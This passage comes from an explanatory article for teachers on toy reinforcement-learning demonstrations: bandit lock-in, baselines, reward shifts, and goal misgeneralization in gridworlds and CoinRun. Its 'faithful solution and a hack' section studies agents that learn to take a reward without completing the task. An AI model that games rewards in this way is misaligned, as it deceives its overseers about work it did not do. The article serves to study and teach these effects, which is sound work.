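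Whether a Q-learner shows extinction depends on the set-up. In the original lever box, the right lever never gave a reward, so a trained Q-learner's forecast for it would be 0. Once the left lever stopped giving rewards, its forecast would shrink by a tenth on every pull but never fall below 0, and an agent that always picked the lever with the highest forecast would pull left forever. A teacher who wants to show extinction has to give the right lever a small reward during training or make the agent occasionally choose at random. A Q-learner that is frozen after training keeps its behavior, like any other frozen policy.

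Whether a behavior persists after the reward stops thus depends on the algorithm and the set-up. Reinforcement learning in general predicts neither persistence nor extinction. Each run helps correct one wrong belief but can leave students with another.

| Run without reward | Belief it corrects | Belief it may plant |
|---|---|---|
| Frozen policy | An agent needs continuing reward to keep acting | Persistence shows that the agent never aimed at reward |
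| Learning on, no baseline | Getting nothing works as a punishment | Agents never unlearn |
| Baseline fixed at 1 | Falling short of expectations weakens a habit | A wandering agent is searching for the lost reward |
| Bonus for randomness | A habit lasts until some other action pays better | The agent gave up because the reward stopped |
| Q-learning | Every trained agent carries on after its reward ends | An agent that stops must have wanted reward |

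The last entry is probably the hardest to deal with. A Q-learner contains a forecast of reward and uses it to choose actions, so in that sense the striving account fits it better than it fits the REINFORCE agent. But extinction is poor evidence of a forecast, since an entropy bonus can produce a similar curve in a policy without one. It would be safer to show students the update rule alongside the curve.

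### Equal levers and early luck

If A and B start out equally likely in the earlier example, where arms A, B and C give rewards of 1, 1 and 0, the exact average update takes the probability of each to one half. Geodesic simulated a bandit of this kind, with two equally good actions and one worse one. Each run started with the two good actions equally likely and used a leave-one-out baseline. Some runs ended mostly on one good action, and others mostly on the other.

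To see why, suppose the agent happens to draw A, A, B and C in a group of four pulls. The baseline for each pull is the average reward of the other three. Each rewarded pull beats its baseline of 2/3 by 1/3, while the pull of C falls short of its baseline by 1. At a learning rate of 1, averaging over the group raises A's parameter by 1/6 and B's by 1/12, and lowers C's by 1/4. A gains twice as much as B because it was drawn twice. A is now about 9% more likely than B, so it will probably come up more often in the next group too.

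A group containing only A and B doesn't change the policy, because all its rewards are equal. Luck can therefore give A or B a lead only early on, while the agent is still pulling C. Once the agent almost never pulls C, the updates almost stop, and any lead A or B has built up stays roughly the same.

Geodesic compared two settings, one with larger groups, a lower learning rate and more steps, and one with smaller groups, a higher learning rate and fewer steps. The final policies were less scattered in the first setting, as we would expect. If A and B each have probability 0.4, their counts in a group of 400 will usually differ by only about a tenth, whereas a group of four can easily contain twice as many of one as of the other. A lower learning rate also makes each update smaller, which gives later groups a chance to cancel the luck of earlier ones. At a learning rate of 10 instead of 1,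 the lucky group above would have made A 2.3 times as likely as B.

Lattimore (2026), in *A Diffusion Analysis of Policy Gradient for Stochastic Bandits*, found a harsher version of this when two arms with noisy rewards are nearly tied and the other arms are much worse. The analysis treats the updates as a continuous random process. While the policy is dropping the bad arms, the two good ones gain probability at different rates. By the time the bad arms have negligible probability, the policy has in effect picked one of the good arms at random and pulls it almost every time. If it picked the slightly worse one, it has to learn the difference from a very bad starting point.

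Avoiding this takes a learning rate on the order of the squared gap between the best two arms, such as 0.01 for a gap of 0.1 or 0.0001 for a gap of 0.01. With only two arms, a rate just below the gap itself is small enough, so the worse arms are what make the smaller rate necessary. Lattimore (2026), in *A Lyapunov Analysis of Softmax Policy Gradient for Stochastic Bandits*, extended the guarantee for small learning rates to the ordinary step-by-step algorithm and called the requirement "disappointing". The negative result needs more than a handful of arms, and Lattimore doubts that it holds for three, so a class is unlikely to reproduce it in Geodesic's bandit.

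A student shown one run that ended on A will probably say that A was better, or that the agent came to prefer it. Showing the class fifty runs with different random seeds helps, because if the box really is symmetric, about half will favour A and half B. This corrects the belief that a trained agent's behaviour reveals what its designers rewarded most. Students may then conclude that the outcome of training is entirely random, which is an exaggeration, since hardly any of the runs end on C.

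### A faithful solution and a hack

In Geodesic's second experiment, the good options have different average rewards. One action stands for completing a task faithfully, another stands for a hack that collects the reward without completing the task, and the third fails. The imagined model can solve only 80% of tasks faithfully, but the hack always works, so the hack has the higher average reward.

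With exact average updates, a policy that starts with equal chances of the faithful solution and the hack moves to the hack. If the hack starts out rare enough, the policy learns the faithful solution first, but turns towards the hack with more training. In the sampled runs, some starting points led to a wide spread of outcomes, and even from starts that looked safe under exact updates, there was some chance that the policy would sample the hack early and come to favour it.

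Suppose the rewards are 1 for the hack, 0.8 for the faithful solution and 0 for failing, with starting probabilities of 0.01, 0.89 and 0.10. The mean reward is 0.722. The hack's parameter grows at 0.01 × 0.278, or about 0.003, and the faithful solution's at 0.89 × 0.078, or about 0.069. The hack has the higher reward, but it falls further behind because it is rare and because failures keep the mean below 0.8. Mei and Osband call this "self-trapping". A policy that already favours a second-best action keeps moving towards it as long as worse actions keep the mean reward below that action's reward.

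Once the failures are gone, the mean payoff is slightly above 0.8, so the faithful solution is now below average. The hack slowly gains on it, at a rate that depends on how rare the hack has become. The following figures are for this stage, using exact average updates and a learning rate of 1.

| Probability of the hack | Updates until hack and faithful solution are equally common |
|---|---|
| 0.1 | about 33 |
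| 0.01 | about 270 |
| 0.001 | about 2,500 |
| 0.0001 | about 25,000 |

Making the hack ten times rarer makes the wait roughly ten times longer. When the hack starts at a probability of 1%, it takes about 237 of the 270 updates to reach 10%, and the average reward rises only from 0.802 to 0.82 in that time. A class that stops at update 200 will wrongly conclude that the agent has permanently learned to be faithful.

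The run shows that training doesn't always go straight to the option with the highest reward, and that a good start doesn't give permanent protection. Students may wrongly conclude that every trained system must end up hacking. The model ends up hacking because the hack is one of the levers from the beginning, it gives more reward than the alternative, and training never stops. Geodesic stresses that the toy models don't prove that the same effects occur in language models.

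Chance also affects which actions get sampled, which matters when the better action is rare. An agent that tries a lever once in a thousand pulls has about a 90% chance of not trying it in the first hundred. *RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed* (2026) found this effect in models choosing between a usual action, the key, and a rare one, the hammer. When no sampled attempt with the hammer succeeded, training kept rewarding the key, which usually worked, and the hammer lost between a quarter and a half of its already small probability. The paper concludes that rarity makes an action less likely to be learned but does not make learning it impossible, since two runs with the same configuration can end with opposite outcomes.

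### Is lock-in permanent?

When levers have unequal payoffs, plain policy gradient with exact updates eventually settles on the best one, though Mei and Osband point out that escaping a worse lever can take exponentially long. With sampled updates, the agent might also stop trying the best lever before learning anything about it.

*Small steps no more* (2025) proves that this does not happen forever, whatever constant learning rate the agent uses, as long as no two levers have the same average payoff. The proof is for the algorithm without a baseline. Its main idea is that the steps shrink as the policy becomes more certain, so even if the same lever came up every time, the combined probability of the others would fall no faster than 1/t, where t is the number of pulls. The sum 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … grows without limit, so the agent is bound to pull a different lever eventually.

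"Sooner or later" can mean a very long time. The same paper reports an experiment with four arms whose average rewards were 0.2, 0.05, −0.1 and −0.4, with a little noise. There were ten runs at each of four learning rates, and each run started from equal probabilities and lasted a million pulls. Earlier theory would have required a learning rate below about 0.00007 for this problem.

| Learning rate | Runs still far from the best arm after a million pulls |
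|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 10 |
| 10 | 0 of 10 |
| 100 | 1 of 10 |
| 1,000 | 3 of 10 |

Among the runs that escaped, those with higher learning rates did so faster. This bandit is good for teaching because a large learning rate can trap a run for longer than is practical to watch in class, even though, by the theorem, the run eventually escapes.

When levers are tied, by contrast, the reward doesn't favour the one that lost out. In the box with A, B and C, average updates never reverse a lead that A has gained over B. The lock-in is permanent in that sense, but it doesn't reduce the reward. *Small steps no more* doesn't resolve the sampled case with ties, but notes that with exact updates almost no starting point leads to a lasting mixture.

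Some algorithms can also lock in on a worse lever permanently. Unlike plain policy gradient, the natural gradient does not shrink its steps. *The Role of Baselines in Policy Gradient Optimization* (2023) explains that without a baseline, a natural-gradient agent that keeps drawing worse actions drives their combined probability towards 1 exponentially fast. The probabilities of trying the best action on each later step then add up to a finite number, so there is some chance that the agent never tries it again. Subtracting the policy's average payoff as a baseline removes the problem. A teacher who describes lock-in as "just slow" therefore needs to specify the algorithm.

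### Adding a constant to every reward

In a task with a single pull, adding 1 to every reward changes how REINFORCE without a baseline behaves, as we saw with the levers that give 10 and 11. The change should make no difference to an agent that simply ranks outcomes by reward. A lever that gave 1 now gives 2 and one that gave 0 now gives 1, so the first is still better by the same amount.

The agent again starts with even chances of pulling either lever and a learning rate of 0.5. In the first box, the levers pay 1 and 0. On the first pull, choosing the better lever raises its log-odds by 0.5, and choosing the worse one changes nothing. In the second box, the levers pay 2 and 1, so choosing the better lever raises its log-odds by 1.0, and choosing the worse one lowers them by 0.5. The average change on the first pull is +0.25 in both boxes. Starting with three pulls of the worse lever leaves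 the agent's policy unchanged in the first box, but in the second, each of those pulls makes the next more likely. About 22% of runs in the second box start this way, and after the three pulls the agent has a 0.24 probability of choosing the better lever.

Chung, Thomas and colleagues (2020), in *Beyond variance reduction*, studied the effect with the natural gradient. Their levers gave rewards of 1 and 0, and they set the baseline to −1. Subtracting −1 adds 1 to each reward, so the updates are the same as those the program would make with rewards of 2 and 1 and no baseline. They ran 100 agents for 200 steps at each of three step sizes. From the smallest step size to the largest, 5%, 14% and 22% of the runs settled on the worse lever. With any constant baseline between 0 and 1, every update would have made the better lever more likely, whichever lever the agent pulled.

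Suppose such an agent's probability of choosing the better lever has fallen to 0.1 and its step size is 0.5. Pulling the worse lever lowers the better lever's log-odds by about 0.56, and each later pull lowers them by at least 0.5. Multiplying the probabilities of choosing the worse lever on each pull gives about a 77% chance that the agent never tries the better one again. With the same step size, a one-parameter REINFORCE agent would lower the log-odds by only 0.05 on the first pull and by less on each later one. Chung and colleagues prove that plain policy gradient eventually reaches the better lever, but they also saw it stay near the worse one when the baseline was negative.

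Baselines are usually explained as a way to reduce noise, but they also affect which arm the agent settles on. Chung and colleagues showed this using a three-armed bandit with rewards of 1, 0.7 and 0. They took the baseline that minimizes the variance of the updates and either raised or lowered it by one half, which gives two baselines with equal variance. With the lower one, some runs ended on the arm with reward 0.7, while all fifteen runs with the higher one reached the best arm. Because the variance was equal, it cannot explain this difference. A low baseline makes most pulls count as successes, so the agent tends to repeat whatever it did first, whereas a high baseline makes most pulls count as failures, which keeps the agent trying other arms.

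The reward-shift run can correct a class's idea that reward is a goal the program hands to the agent, so that equivalent goals must produce equivalent agents. Rewards are numbers that change the agent's parameters, and here their absolute size matters. But the run is weaker evidence than it looks against the view that the agent strives for reward. An agent that ranks outcomes by reward is unaffected by the added constant only if it already knows what reward each lever gives. A Q-learner whose forecasts both start at 0, and which always picks the lever with the highest forecast and breaks ties at random, will find the better lever when the rewards are 1 and 0. When the rewards are 2 and 1, a first pull of the worse lever raises its forecast to 0.1, while the other forecast is still 0, so the agent never tries the better lever. Half the runs end on the worse lever, even though this agent chooses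 by forecast reward. Sensitivity to the constant therefore shows that an agent learns from samples, but not whether it forecasts reward.

Students may also conclude that reward does not matter, since an irrelevant constant can decide the outcome. Repeating the run with a leave-one-out baseline should help. The constant raises each reward and its baseline by the same amount, so it cancels exactly and only the difference in payoff remains. *Rate or Fate?* (2026) reaches a related conclusion in a bandit model of language models trained on automatically checked answers. In this setting, whether wrong answers spread or die out depends solely on how much more often the checker accepts right answers than wrong ones. A checker that accepts everything gives every answer the same reward, so the language model has no tendency to improve.

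Shifting the reward is equivalent to shifting the baseline in a bandit, but this does not carry over to tasks with many steps. Suppose that reaching the exit of a grid gives a reward of 1 and ends the episode, which is limited to 50 steps. An agent that leaves in 8 steps receives a total of 1. If the designer adds 0.1 to the reward on every step, leaving in 8 steps gives 1.8, while wandering until the limit gives 5. The best policy has changed, so even an agent that knew every reward would now behave differently. This matters when a class moves on to a gridworld after seeing that adding a constant does not change the ranking of levers.

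## Gridworld demonstrations of learned proxies

In the usual gridworld demonstration, an agent learns to reach a coin that is always in the same corner, and then the teacher moves the coin. If the agent still walks to the now-empty corner, it seems to be following a proxy, a feature that coincided with reward during training. Researchers call this goal misgeneralization if the reward was correct and the agent still acts competently in the new situation. Whether walking to the corner shows either of these depends on the policy's inputs.

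### What the policy can observe

In a five-by-five grid with the coin in the bottom right corner, the simplest policy is a table with one row per cell, where each row holds preferences among the four directions. After training, the rows favour moves towards the corner. If the teacher moves or removes the coin, the agent still walks to the corner, because it observes only its own cell. The run is therefore as uninformative as the one with the frozen agent in the rewired lever box.

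*Policy Gradient & REINFORCE*, a classroom page from Oakland University, shows the policy as four percentages for the agent's current cell, all 25% at the start. A student can't tell from these percentages whether the goal's position affects the policy.

Adding the coin's position to the table doesn't help. The table now has 25 × 25 = 625 rows, and training with the coin in one corner changes at most 25 of them. The other 600 keep their starting values, so when the coin moves, the agent chooses each direction with probability 25%. This is a loss of skill, and the definition in *Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) excludes agents that break down or act at random.

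Goal misgeneralization is easy to confuse with capability failure. *Learning Tree-Based Models with Gradient Descent* (2026) presents a case study of goal misgeneralization in which the policy is a readable decision tree and the goal is always in the top right corner during training. When the goal or the nearby lava moves, the agent gets stuck. It is useful that one could predict this from the tree before the test, but the example shows a capability failure because the stuck agent isn't competently pursuing any goal.

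In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) proposed a statistical test for the difference. It estimates the probability that a path came from a policy heading for some cell rather than from an arbitrary rule. In a small gridworld, a path to the goal's old location got a probability of 0.9999 of being goal-directed, while a memorized route that failed when the starting point changed got 0.07. The position-only table would presumably pass too, since its path to the corner looks just as goal-directed, so a teacher still has to check the policy's inputs.

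A gridworld demonstrates a learned proxy only if the agent observes the coin and what it learns with the coin in one place carries over to other places. Carrying over requires shared parameters, as in the lamp and fan example.

### Two features that always agree

Two weights are enough. An agent stands at a junction and goes left or right. It observes the direction of the coin as a number of size 1 and the direction of a wall as a number of size 2, perhaps because the wall fills more of its view. Both numbers are positive if the object is on the right and negative if it is on the left. The policy and its REINFORCE update are those of the lamp and the fan, except that each observation x_i now has a size. The score is s = θ_c x_c + θ_w x_w, with one weight for the coin and one for the wall, and each weight changes by

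$$\Delta\theta_i=\alpha\,(R-b)\,(y-p)\,x_i,$$

where p is the chance of going right and y is 1 for a move to the right. The agent gets a reward of 1 for reaching the coin and 0 otherwise. In training, the coin always lies beside the wall.

Both weights start at 0, the learning rate is 1, and there is no baseline. The coin and the wall are on the right, and the agent happens to go right. The coin's weight rises by 0.5 × 1 = 0.5 and the wall's by 0.5 × 2 = 1. The wall's weight also moves twice as far on every later update, so it stays twice as large as the coin's. Because the wall's observation is also twice as large, the wall always contributes four times as much to the score as the coin.

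| Rewarded choices | Coin's weight | Wall's weight | Correct choice in training | Goes to the wall if the two conflict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 92% | 82% |
| 10 | 0.82 | 1.64 | 98% | 92% |
| about 28 | 1.00 | 2.00 | 99% | 95% |

In the last row, the coin contributes 1 and the wall 4. When the teacher puts them on opposite sides, the difference is 3 in favor of the wall, which gives about a 95% probability of moving toward it. The programmer wrote a reward only for the coin, but a reward for the wall would have been identical during training.

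A class should also run the controls. Contributions grow with the square of an observation's size, so if the coin has size 3 and the wall has size 2, the coin outweighs the wall by 9 to 4 and the agent goes to the coin. If the sizes are equal, the agent favors neither. The designer's encoding determines which feature the agent follows in this example, and if a teacher leaves that out, students will get the impression that proxies always beat intended goals.

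The starting weights matter too. If the coin's weight begins at 3 instead of 0, the agent already chooses correctly 95% of the time, so the updates are small. The wall's contribution overtakes the coin's only after roughly 600 rewarded choices.

Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, found both effects in a much larger experiment. They trained agents in 8×8 mazes to reach an object with a particular colour and shape, then trained some of them on a different object. They tested each agent in mazes with two objects, often in combinations it had never met. Some features carried over to new objects more strongly than others. Features of the original goal still influenced agents after they had trained on another goal, and a feature shared by both goals hindered learning about the new features.

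To predict these preferences, Brown and Young used a model that is essentially the junction example with ten weights. It gives every object a value, the sum of the contributions of its features, and imitates training by moving the weights up the gradient. A matrix S describes how strongly each feature registers. If the weights start at zero, training on an object with features φ gives another object φ′ the value

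$$\frac{1}{\tau}\cdot\frac{\phi'\cdot SS^{T}\phi}{\lVert S^{T}\phi\rVert^{2}},$$

where τ is the weight of an entropy bonus. At the junction, S has 1 and 2 on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere, so the coin gets a fifth of the total value and the wall four fifths. With a bonus weight of 0.2, the total settles at 5, which gives exactly the contributions of 1 and 4.

The model fitted 298 agents with 57 shared parameters. A version that Brown and Young fitted only to agents with one training stage also predicted those with two. But each agent had only one random seed, and a variant that ignored the order of training did almost as well. The order of training does have an effect, but it seems to account for only a small part of the variation.

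### CoinRun, the mazes and the monsters

The classic experiments are from 2021 and 2022 and mostly used neural networks that play simple video games from pixels. In CoinRun, the agent starts on the left of a level and has to get past enemies and obstacles to a coin. Reaching the coin gives the only reward, 10, and ends the episode. Langosco and colleagues trained agents with PPO on varied levels in which the coin was always at the far right, next to a wall. When they placed the coin at random, the agents still got to the end of the levels but generally ignored the coin.

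It is slightly too strong to say that the agent ignored the coin. Langosco and colleagues calculated how often an agent would miss the coin if it were invisible, and their agent missed it less often than that. *CoinRun* (2023) reports a small advantage for its own conventionally trained agent and suggests a mundane explanation, that the agent had learned to avoid monsters, lava and getting stuck.

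In a maze version, a mouse learned to find cheese that was always in the upper right corner. When the cheese was elsewhere, the mouse still went to the corner. Langosco and colleagues also varied the cheese's position within a region around the corner during training, so that the cheese was no longer always in the corner itself. The mouse kept relying on location until the region was quite large.

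In another maze, an agent trained to reach a yellow diagonal line had to choose between a red line and a yellow gem. It chose the gem in 89% of 102 trials, following colour over shape. *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) got the same result in a simplified 5×5 maze, and notes that even an agent moving at random usually reaches one of the objects before time runs out. Reaching an object is therefore weak evidence of skill, and a class needs a random agent for comparison. Brown and Young's agents, by contrast, generalized more by shape than by colour. Which feature an agent follows evidently depends on the network and the images, so "agents prefer colour" shouldn't be taught as a finding about reinforcement learning.

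In a fourth task, opening a chest gave a reward and used up a key. Langosco and colleagues trained the agent with twice as many chests as keys, which made keys scarce, and tested it with twice as many keys as chests. In the test, the agent went out of its way to collect all the keys before opening the last chest, although half of the keys were useless. Occasionally it spent the rest of an episode trying to collect the keys in its inventory, which the game displays in a corner of the screen.

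Monster Gridworld, by Shah and colleagues, is closer to something a class could build. Apples give +1 and a collision with a monster gives −1. Shields give no reward, but a shielded agent that meets a monster destroys it and loses the shield. One agent was trained on 25-step episodes, in which monsters were almost always present. In 200-step test episodes, it often destroyed all the monsters and then kept collecting shields when it could have been collecting apples. An agent trained on 100-step episodes did not do this, because its training had included situations without monsters.

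In Shah and colleagues' Tree Gridworld, the agent never stops learning, so there is no separate test phase. It earns reward by chopping trees, which regrow faster when more are left. At first it chops so poorly that getting better always earns more reward. It then becomes good enough to cut down nearly everything, goes through a long period of almost no reward, and eventually learns to chop sustainably. A learned proxy therefore need not be permanent, as long as training continues and the agent can recover. When the researchers set the minimum regrowth rate to zero, the agent drove the trees extinct.

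### How many counterexamples does it take?

The obvious remedy is to include training levels in which the proxy and the goal conflict. In CoinRun, generalization improved greatly when 2% of training levels had randomly placed coins, but this result doesn't establish 2% as a general rule.

Suppose that the coin and wall are on opposite sides at one in ten training junctions, with the reward still at the coin. With average updates, zero starting weights and a learning rate of 1, the policy starts to favor the coin's side at these junctions after about 40 updates. If only one junction in a hundred has this conflict, the switch takes more than 4,000 updates. The average reward is close to 0.99 for most of that time, so a class would see no reason to keep training.

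Counterexamples are slow to work here partly because the agent has to discover what to do in them. If its chance of choosing the coin in a conflict is p, the average push towards the coin is proportional to p(1 − p), which is almost zero once the wall dominates. In supervised learning, where each example comes with the right answer, the push is proportional to 1 − p and stays large. *When Data Imbalance Helps* (2026) describes a benefit of this in supervised networks, where rare counterexamples gain influence because the shortcut examples produce little further change once the network handles them well. With the weights at 1 and 2, conflicts making up less than 1% of the examples would be enough to stop the wall's weight growing in a supervised learner, while the REINFORCE agent would need about 13%.

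Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, measured such thresholds in three gridworlds. In the first, cheese is usually in the top left corner; in the second, it is usually on a dish; and the third is a version of keys and chests. They varied the share of training levels where the proxy and the goal conflict from 0.001% to 10%. Agents given ordinary training followed the proxy until the share reached about 10% in the corner and key tasks, but only about 1% in the dish task. Much longer training helped slightly in the dish task.

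They also prove that rare conflicts may not be enough to prevent training from producing an agent that follows the proxy. If returns are scaled from 0 to 1 and a share α of levels involve a conflict, an agent that always follows the proxy can lose at most α on average. Training that stops within some small distance of the best possible average return may therefore produce such an agent whenever α is smaller than that distance, though the theorem doesn't guarantee that it will.

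Their remedy is to choose training levels by regret, the amount by which the agent's return falls short of the best possible return on that level. An agent that walks to the corner has high regret on levels where the cheese is elsewhere, so the program shows it more of those levels. In the corner task, all the regret-based methods generalized correctly when conflicts made up 1% of levels. The most flexible method also edits levels to make similar ones. When it could calculate regret exactly, it generalized correctly in all three tasks at every nonzero share of conflicts tested.

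Exact regret is rarely available outside such small worlds. When regret was estimated from the agent's own past results, the same flexible method did worse than ordinary training on keys and chests. High returns were hard to achieve in the conflicting levels, which made the estimate inaccurate. The approach is promising for known worlds, but it isn't guaranteed to work, because it also depends on the reward being right in the conflicting levels and on the program being able to find or create such levels.

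### Two ways to misread an edited reward

Teachers often change the reward instead of moving the coin. *Q-Learning Lab* (Jueng, 2026) gives a full account of how this can go wrong, though it does not use policy gradient or demonstrate a learned proxy. The agent starts in the top left of a 5×5 grid and gets +10 for reaching the goal at the bottom right. Two pits end the episode with −10, and each step costs 0.1. The agent uses Q-learning with a table, so what it learns about one cell affects another only through the forecasts of neighbouring cells.

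A student changes the pit reward from −10 to +5, and the agent now ends in a pit in all ten random seeds. This looks like reward hacking, or specification gaming, in which an agent scores well through an unintended solution. Jueng admits to first reading it that way.

The arithmetic shows otherwise. Each later reward counts for 0.95 times as much as one a step earlier. The nearest pit is four steps away, so with a pit reward of R the route is worth

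$$-0.1\,(1+0.95+0.95^2)+0.95^3R.$$

The goal takes eight steps, and the same calculation gives 6.38.

| Pit reward | Value of going to the pit | Value of going to the goal | Best route | What Q-learning does |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −10 | −8.86 | 6.38 | Goal | Goal |
| +5 | 4.00 | 6.38 | Goal | Pit, in 10 of 10 seeds |
| +20 | 16.86 | 6.38 | Pit | Pit, in 10 of 10 seeds |

The pit becomes the best choice only when its reward is above 7.774. At +5, the agent would earn more by going to the goal, so it isn't exploiting a badly written reward. The pit is closer and ends the episode, so the agent keeps landing there before it can discover the goal. At +20, the pit is the best choice under the reward as written, so the mistake is in the reward.

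The agent behaves the same way in the +5 and +20 runs. As with the equal levers, behaviour alone doesn't show what the reward favours. Jueng recommends calculating the best policy for the edited rewards and comparing the agent with it, which takes a couple of minutes on a grid this small. A class that sees only the +20 run may conclude that trained agents always find the highest reward, so it should see the +5 run too.

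The same comparison exposes a fault in an experiment that many teachers would try next, which is to remove the reward for the goal, as with the levers, and watch whether the agent still goes there. On Jueng's grid, even an agent that only maximizes reward should still go there. Each step gives a reward of −0.1. Walking to the goal takes seven steps, for a discounted total of −0.60, and then the episode ends. Wandering forever gives a discounted total of −2.0. Going to the goal is still the best policy because it ends the step penalties. Avoiding the goal would become better only if the goal's reward fell below −2, so the agent should still walk there even if that reward were −1.

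This does not prove that reward had built a habit which no longer needs reward, or that the agent had come to value the goal for its own sake, though a class could easily take it that way. A good control is to train a new agent with the goal reward at zero from the start. If it also learns to walk to the goal, the old agent's persistence is no evidence of a habit. To remove the confound, the teacher can set the penalties for steps and bumps to zero, or let the episode continue after the agent reaches the goal.

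Brown and Young's mazes also have this structure, with a penalty of 0.1 per step, a reward of +1 at the goal and a limit of 200 steps. This doesn't undermine their results, since they never removed the goal's reward, but anyone who uses their maze for a removal experiment will have this problem. CoinRun avoids it because it has no step penalty.

### Does the agent want the corner?

Several guesses about what the agent would do in other mazes usually fit the same run. "The mouse wants the corner" is one of them. Students often adopt it when they give up the idea that the mouse wants reward, and the demonstration seems to suggest it.

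Langosco and colleagues acknowledge that in CoinRun, an agent heading for the tall wall at the end would look just like one that moves right. When they made the wall permeable, the agent ran straight through it all 114 times it got there, which suggests that it had learned to move right rather than to reach the wall. PPO also trains a second network, the critic, to estimate future reward. The critic gave its highest estimates just before the wall, and the presence of a coin made no discernible difference to those estimates. So the policy and the critic had learned different proxies, and it is hard to say which of them "the agent's desire" would refer to.

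Closer study makes the maze agent look even less like a corner-seeker. In *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023), including Turner, examined a network from Langosco and colleagues that had trained with the cheese somewhere in the top-right 5×5 region. They collected about 5,000 mazes in which the agent has to choose between the path to the cheese and the path to the corner. Always predicting that the agent will reach the cheese is right 71.4% of the time. Adding three distances to the prediction, such as the distance from the fork to the cheese, raises this to 82.4%. The agent was more likely to go for cheese that was close in a straight line, even after controlling for the number of steps to get there.

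Mini and colleagues then found eleven channels, out of 128 at one stage of the network, whose activity follows the position of the cheese. When they replaced this activity with values from a maze where the cheese was elsewhere, the agent's most likely move at the fork changed in 40% of cases, compared with 11% when the values came from a maze with the cheese in the same place. Raising a single value in one channel often sent the agent towards a spot they chose. This didn't always work, and moving the actual cheese worked better, so the network must have other ways of tracking the cheese. These results are direct evidence that the network, though best known for ignoring the cheese, contains a representation that steers the agent towards it.

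The junction agent can show the same dependence on circumstances with no added parts. Its weights stay at 1 for the coin and 2 for the wall, but the coin looks bigger when it is near. At size 1 the coin contributes 1 against the wall's 4, and the agent nearly always goes to the wall. At size 5 the coin contributes 5, and the agent chooses it 73% of the time. It would be odd to say that the agent's desires changed as it approached the coin. A teacher can show the class the two weights and ask them to predict the next choice.

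Describing an agent by what it tends to pursue can still be a good summary if it predicts cases that went into neither the training nor the description. Brown and Young gave each object a score for each agent and used the scores to predict choices between held-back pairs. They predicted the more frequent choice correctly in about 90% of cases, although nothing in training required the agents to be consistent about new objects. Shah and colleagues define goals in this behavioural way and explicitly don't require an internal representation or a desire.

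Running past the coin does not by itself refute the striving account either. As with the frozen lever agent, the agent gets no sign in the test levels that the reward has moved, so an agent that aimed at reward and expected it at the end of the level would also run past the coin. The permeable wall result is some evidence against this reading, because the agent left the place where the critic's forecast of reward was highest, but the policy could in principle contain a different forecast.

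Shah and colleagues describe an agent that had to visit coloured spheres in the right order. In training, it could often follow a partner that knew the order, and it received its past reward as an observation. In the test, its partner visited the spheres in a wrong order. The agent kept following, collected one penalty after another, and scored far below a policy that moves at random. An agent that used its observed reward to decide what to do next would have left the partner after the early penalties. But the partner had always been right in training, so the agent had no chance to learn that a penalty could mean it should stop following.

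## Toy agents that do respond to reward

The follower in Shah and colleagues' task observed its penalties but had never had a reason to use them. A much simpler agent can use the reward it observes. Suppose the left of two levers gives a reward of 1 on 80% of pulls and the right on 20%. A policy with fixed parameters observes which lever it pulled last and whether that pull was rewarded. It pulls the same lever again after a reward and switches otherwise.

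On the better lever, the agent wins and stays 80% of the time. On the worse lever, it loses and leaves 80% of the time. Wherever it is, its next pull goes to the better lever with probability 0.8, so per pull it earns

$$0.8\times0.8+0.2\times0.2=0.68.$$

Pulling at random would earn 0.5, and always pulling the better lever would earn 0.8. If the teacher swaps the payoffs, the agent is back on the better lever 80% of the time after one pull under the new payoffs.

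If the teacher stops all reward, every pull is a loss, so the win-stay agent alternates between left and right from then on, even though none of its parameters have changed. This shows students that a frozen policy can react to losing its reward. They may have believed otherwise if they had seen only the frozen lever agent, which had no reward input.

It may also convince students that the agent wants reward, so the class needs two controls. In the first, the teacher reverses the rule, so that the agent switches after a win and stays after a loss. This agent responds to reward just as strictly, but it earns only 0.32 per pull, and when the reward stops it settles permanently on one lever. In the second, the teacher disconnects both levers and feeds the original agent a constant 1 as its "last reward". The agent stays on the same lever indefinitely, even though the training program records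 only zeros. For a frozen policy, the reward input is just another observation, like the lamp or the fan.

It is harder to say whether the win-stay agent forecasts reward. If the two levers are equally likely to be the better one and the agent remembers only its last pull, the chance that it just pulled the better lever is 0.8 after a win and 0.2 after a loss. An agent that correctly forecast reward would therefore also stay after a win and switch after a loss. But no number in the win-stay policy represents expected reward. The designer could have chosen the rule by calculating these probabilities, or training could have found it without anyone calculating them.

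### How training produces such a policy

REINFORCE can learn the rule with a single weight, θ. At the start of each episode, the program chooses with equal probability which lever will give a reward 80% of the time. The first pull is random, and the agent chooses the second. The observation x is +1 if the first pull favours left (a win on the left or a loss on the right) and −1 if it favours right. The log-odds of choosing left are θx, and the update is the same as in the junction example with the coin and the wall.

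The lever that the first pull favours then pays on 68% of second pulls, and the other lever on 32%. If p is the probability that the agent follows the first pull's evidence, the average change in θ is

$$\alpha\,p(1-p)(0.68-0.32).$$

With a learning rate of 1, this is 0.09 at the start, and about 37 average updates raise p from 50% to 90%. The formula is the same one that gave the lever agent its fixed preference for left, but here it produces an agent that responds to reward.

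The coin toss matters because if left is always the better lever, and the policy has a constant that can favour left, the agent ends up pulling left nearly every time, whatever happened on the first pull. Reward is still an input, but the agent can choose the better lever without it.

Larger versions replace the single weight with a recurrent network, which carries a set of numbers called the hidden state from one step to the next. In *RL²*, Duan, Schulman and colleagues (2016) gave such a network its last action and reward as well as the usual observations. Their program draws a task at random, lets the agent play several episodes of it, and then clears the hidden state before the next task. It adjusts the weights to increase the total reward over all the episodes of a task, so the agent gets more reward if it works out early which task it faces. *Meta-Learning and Meta-Reinforcement Learning*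 (2026), a review, describes the result as slow learning in the weights and fast adaptation in the hidden state. The fast adaptation continues after the weights stop changing. Researchers call it in-context reinforcement learning, which *When Do We Need LLMs?* (2026) defines as doing well on unfamiliar tasks without further training.

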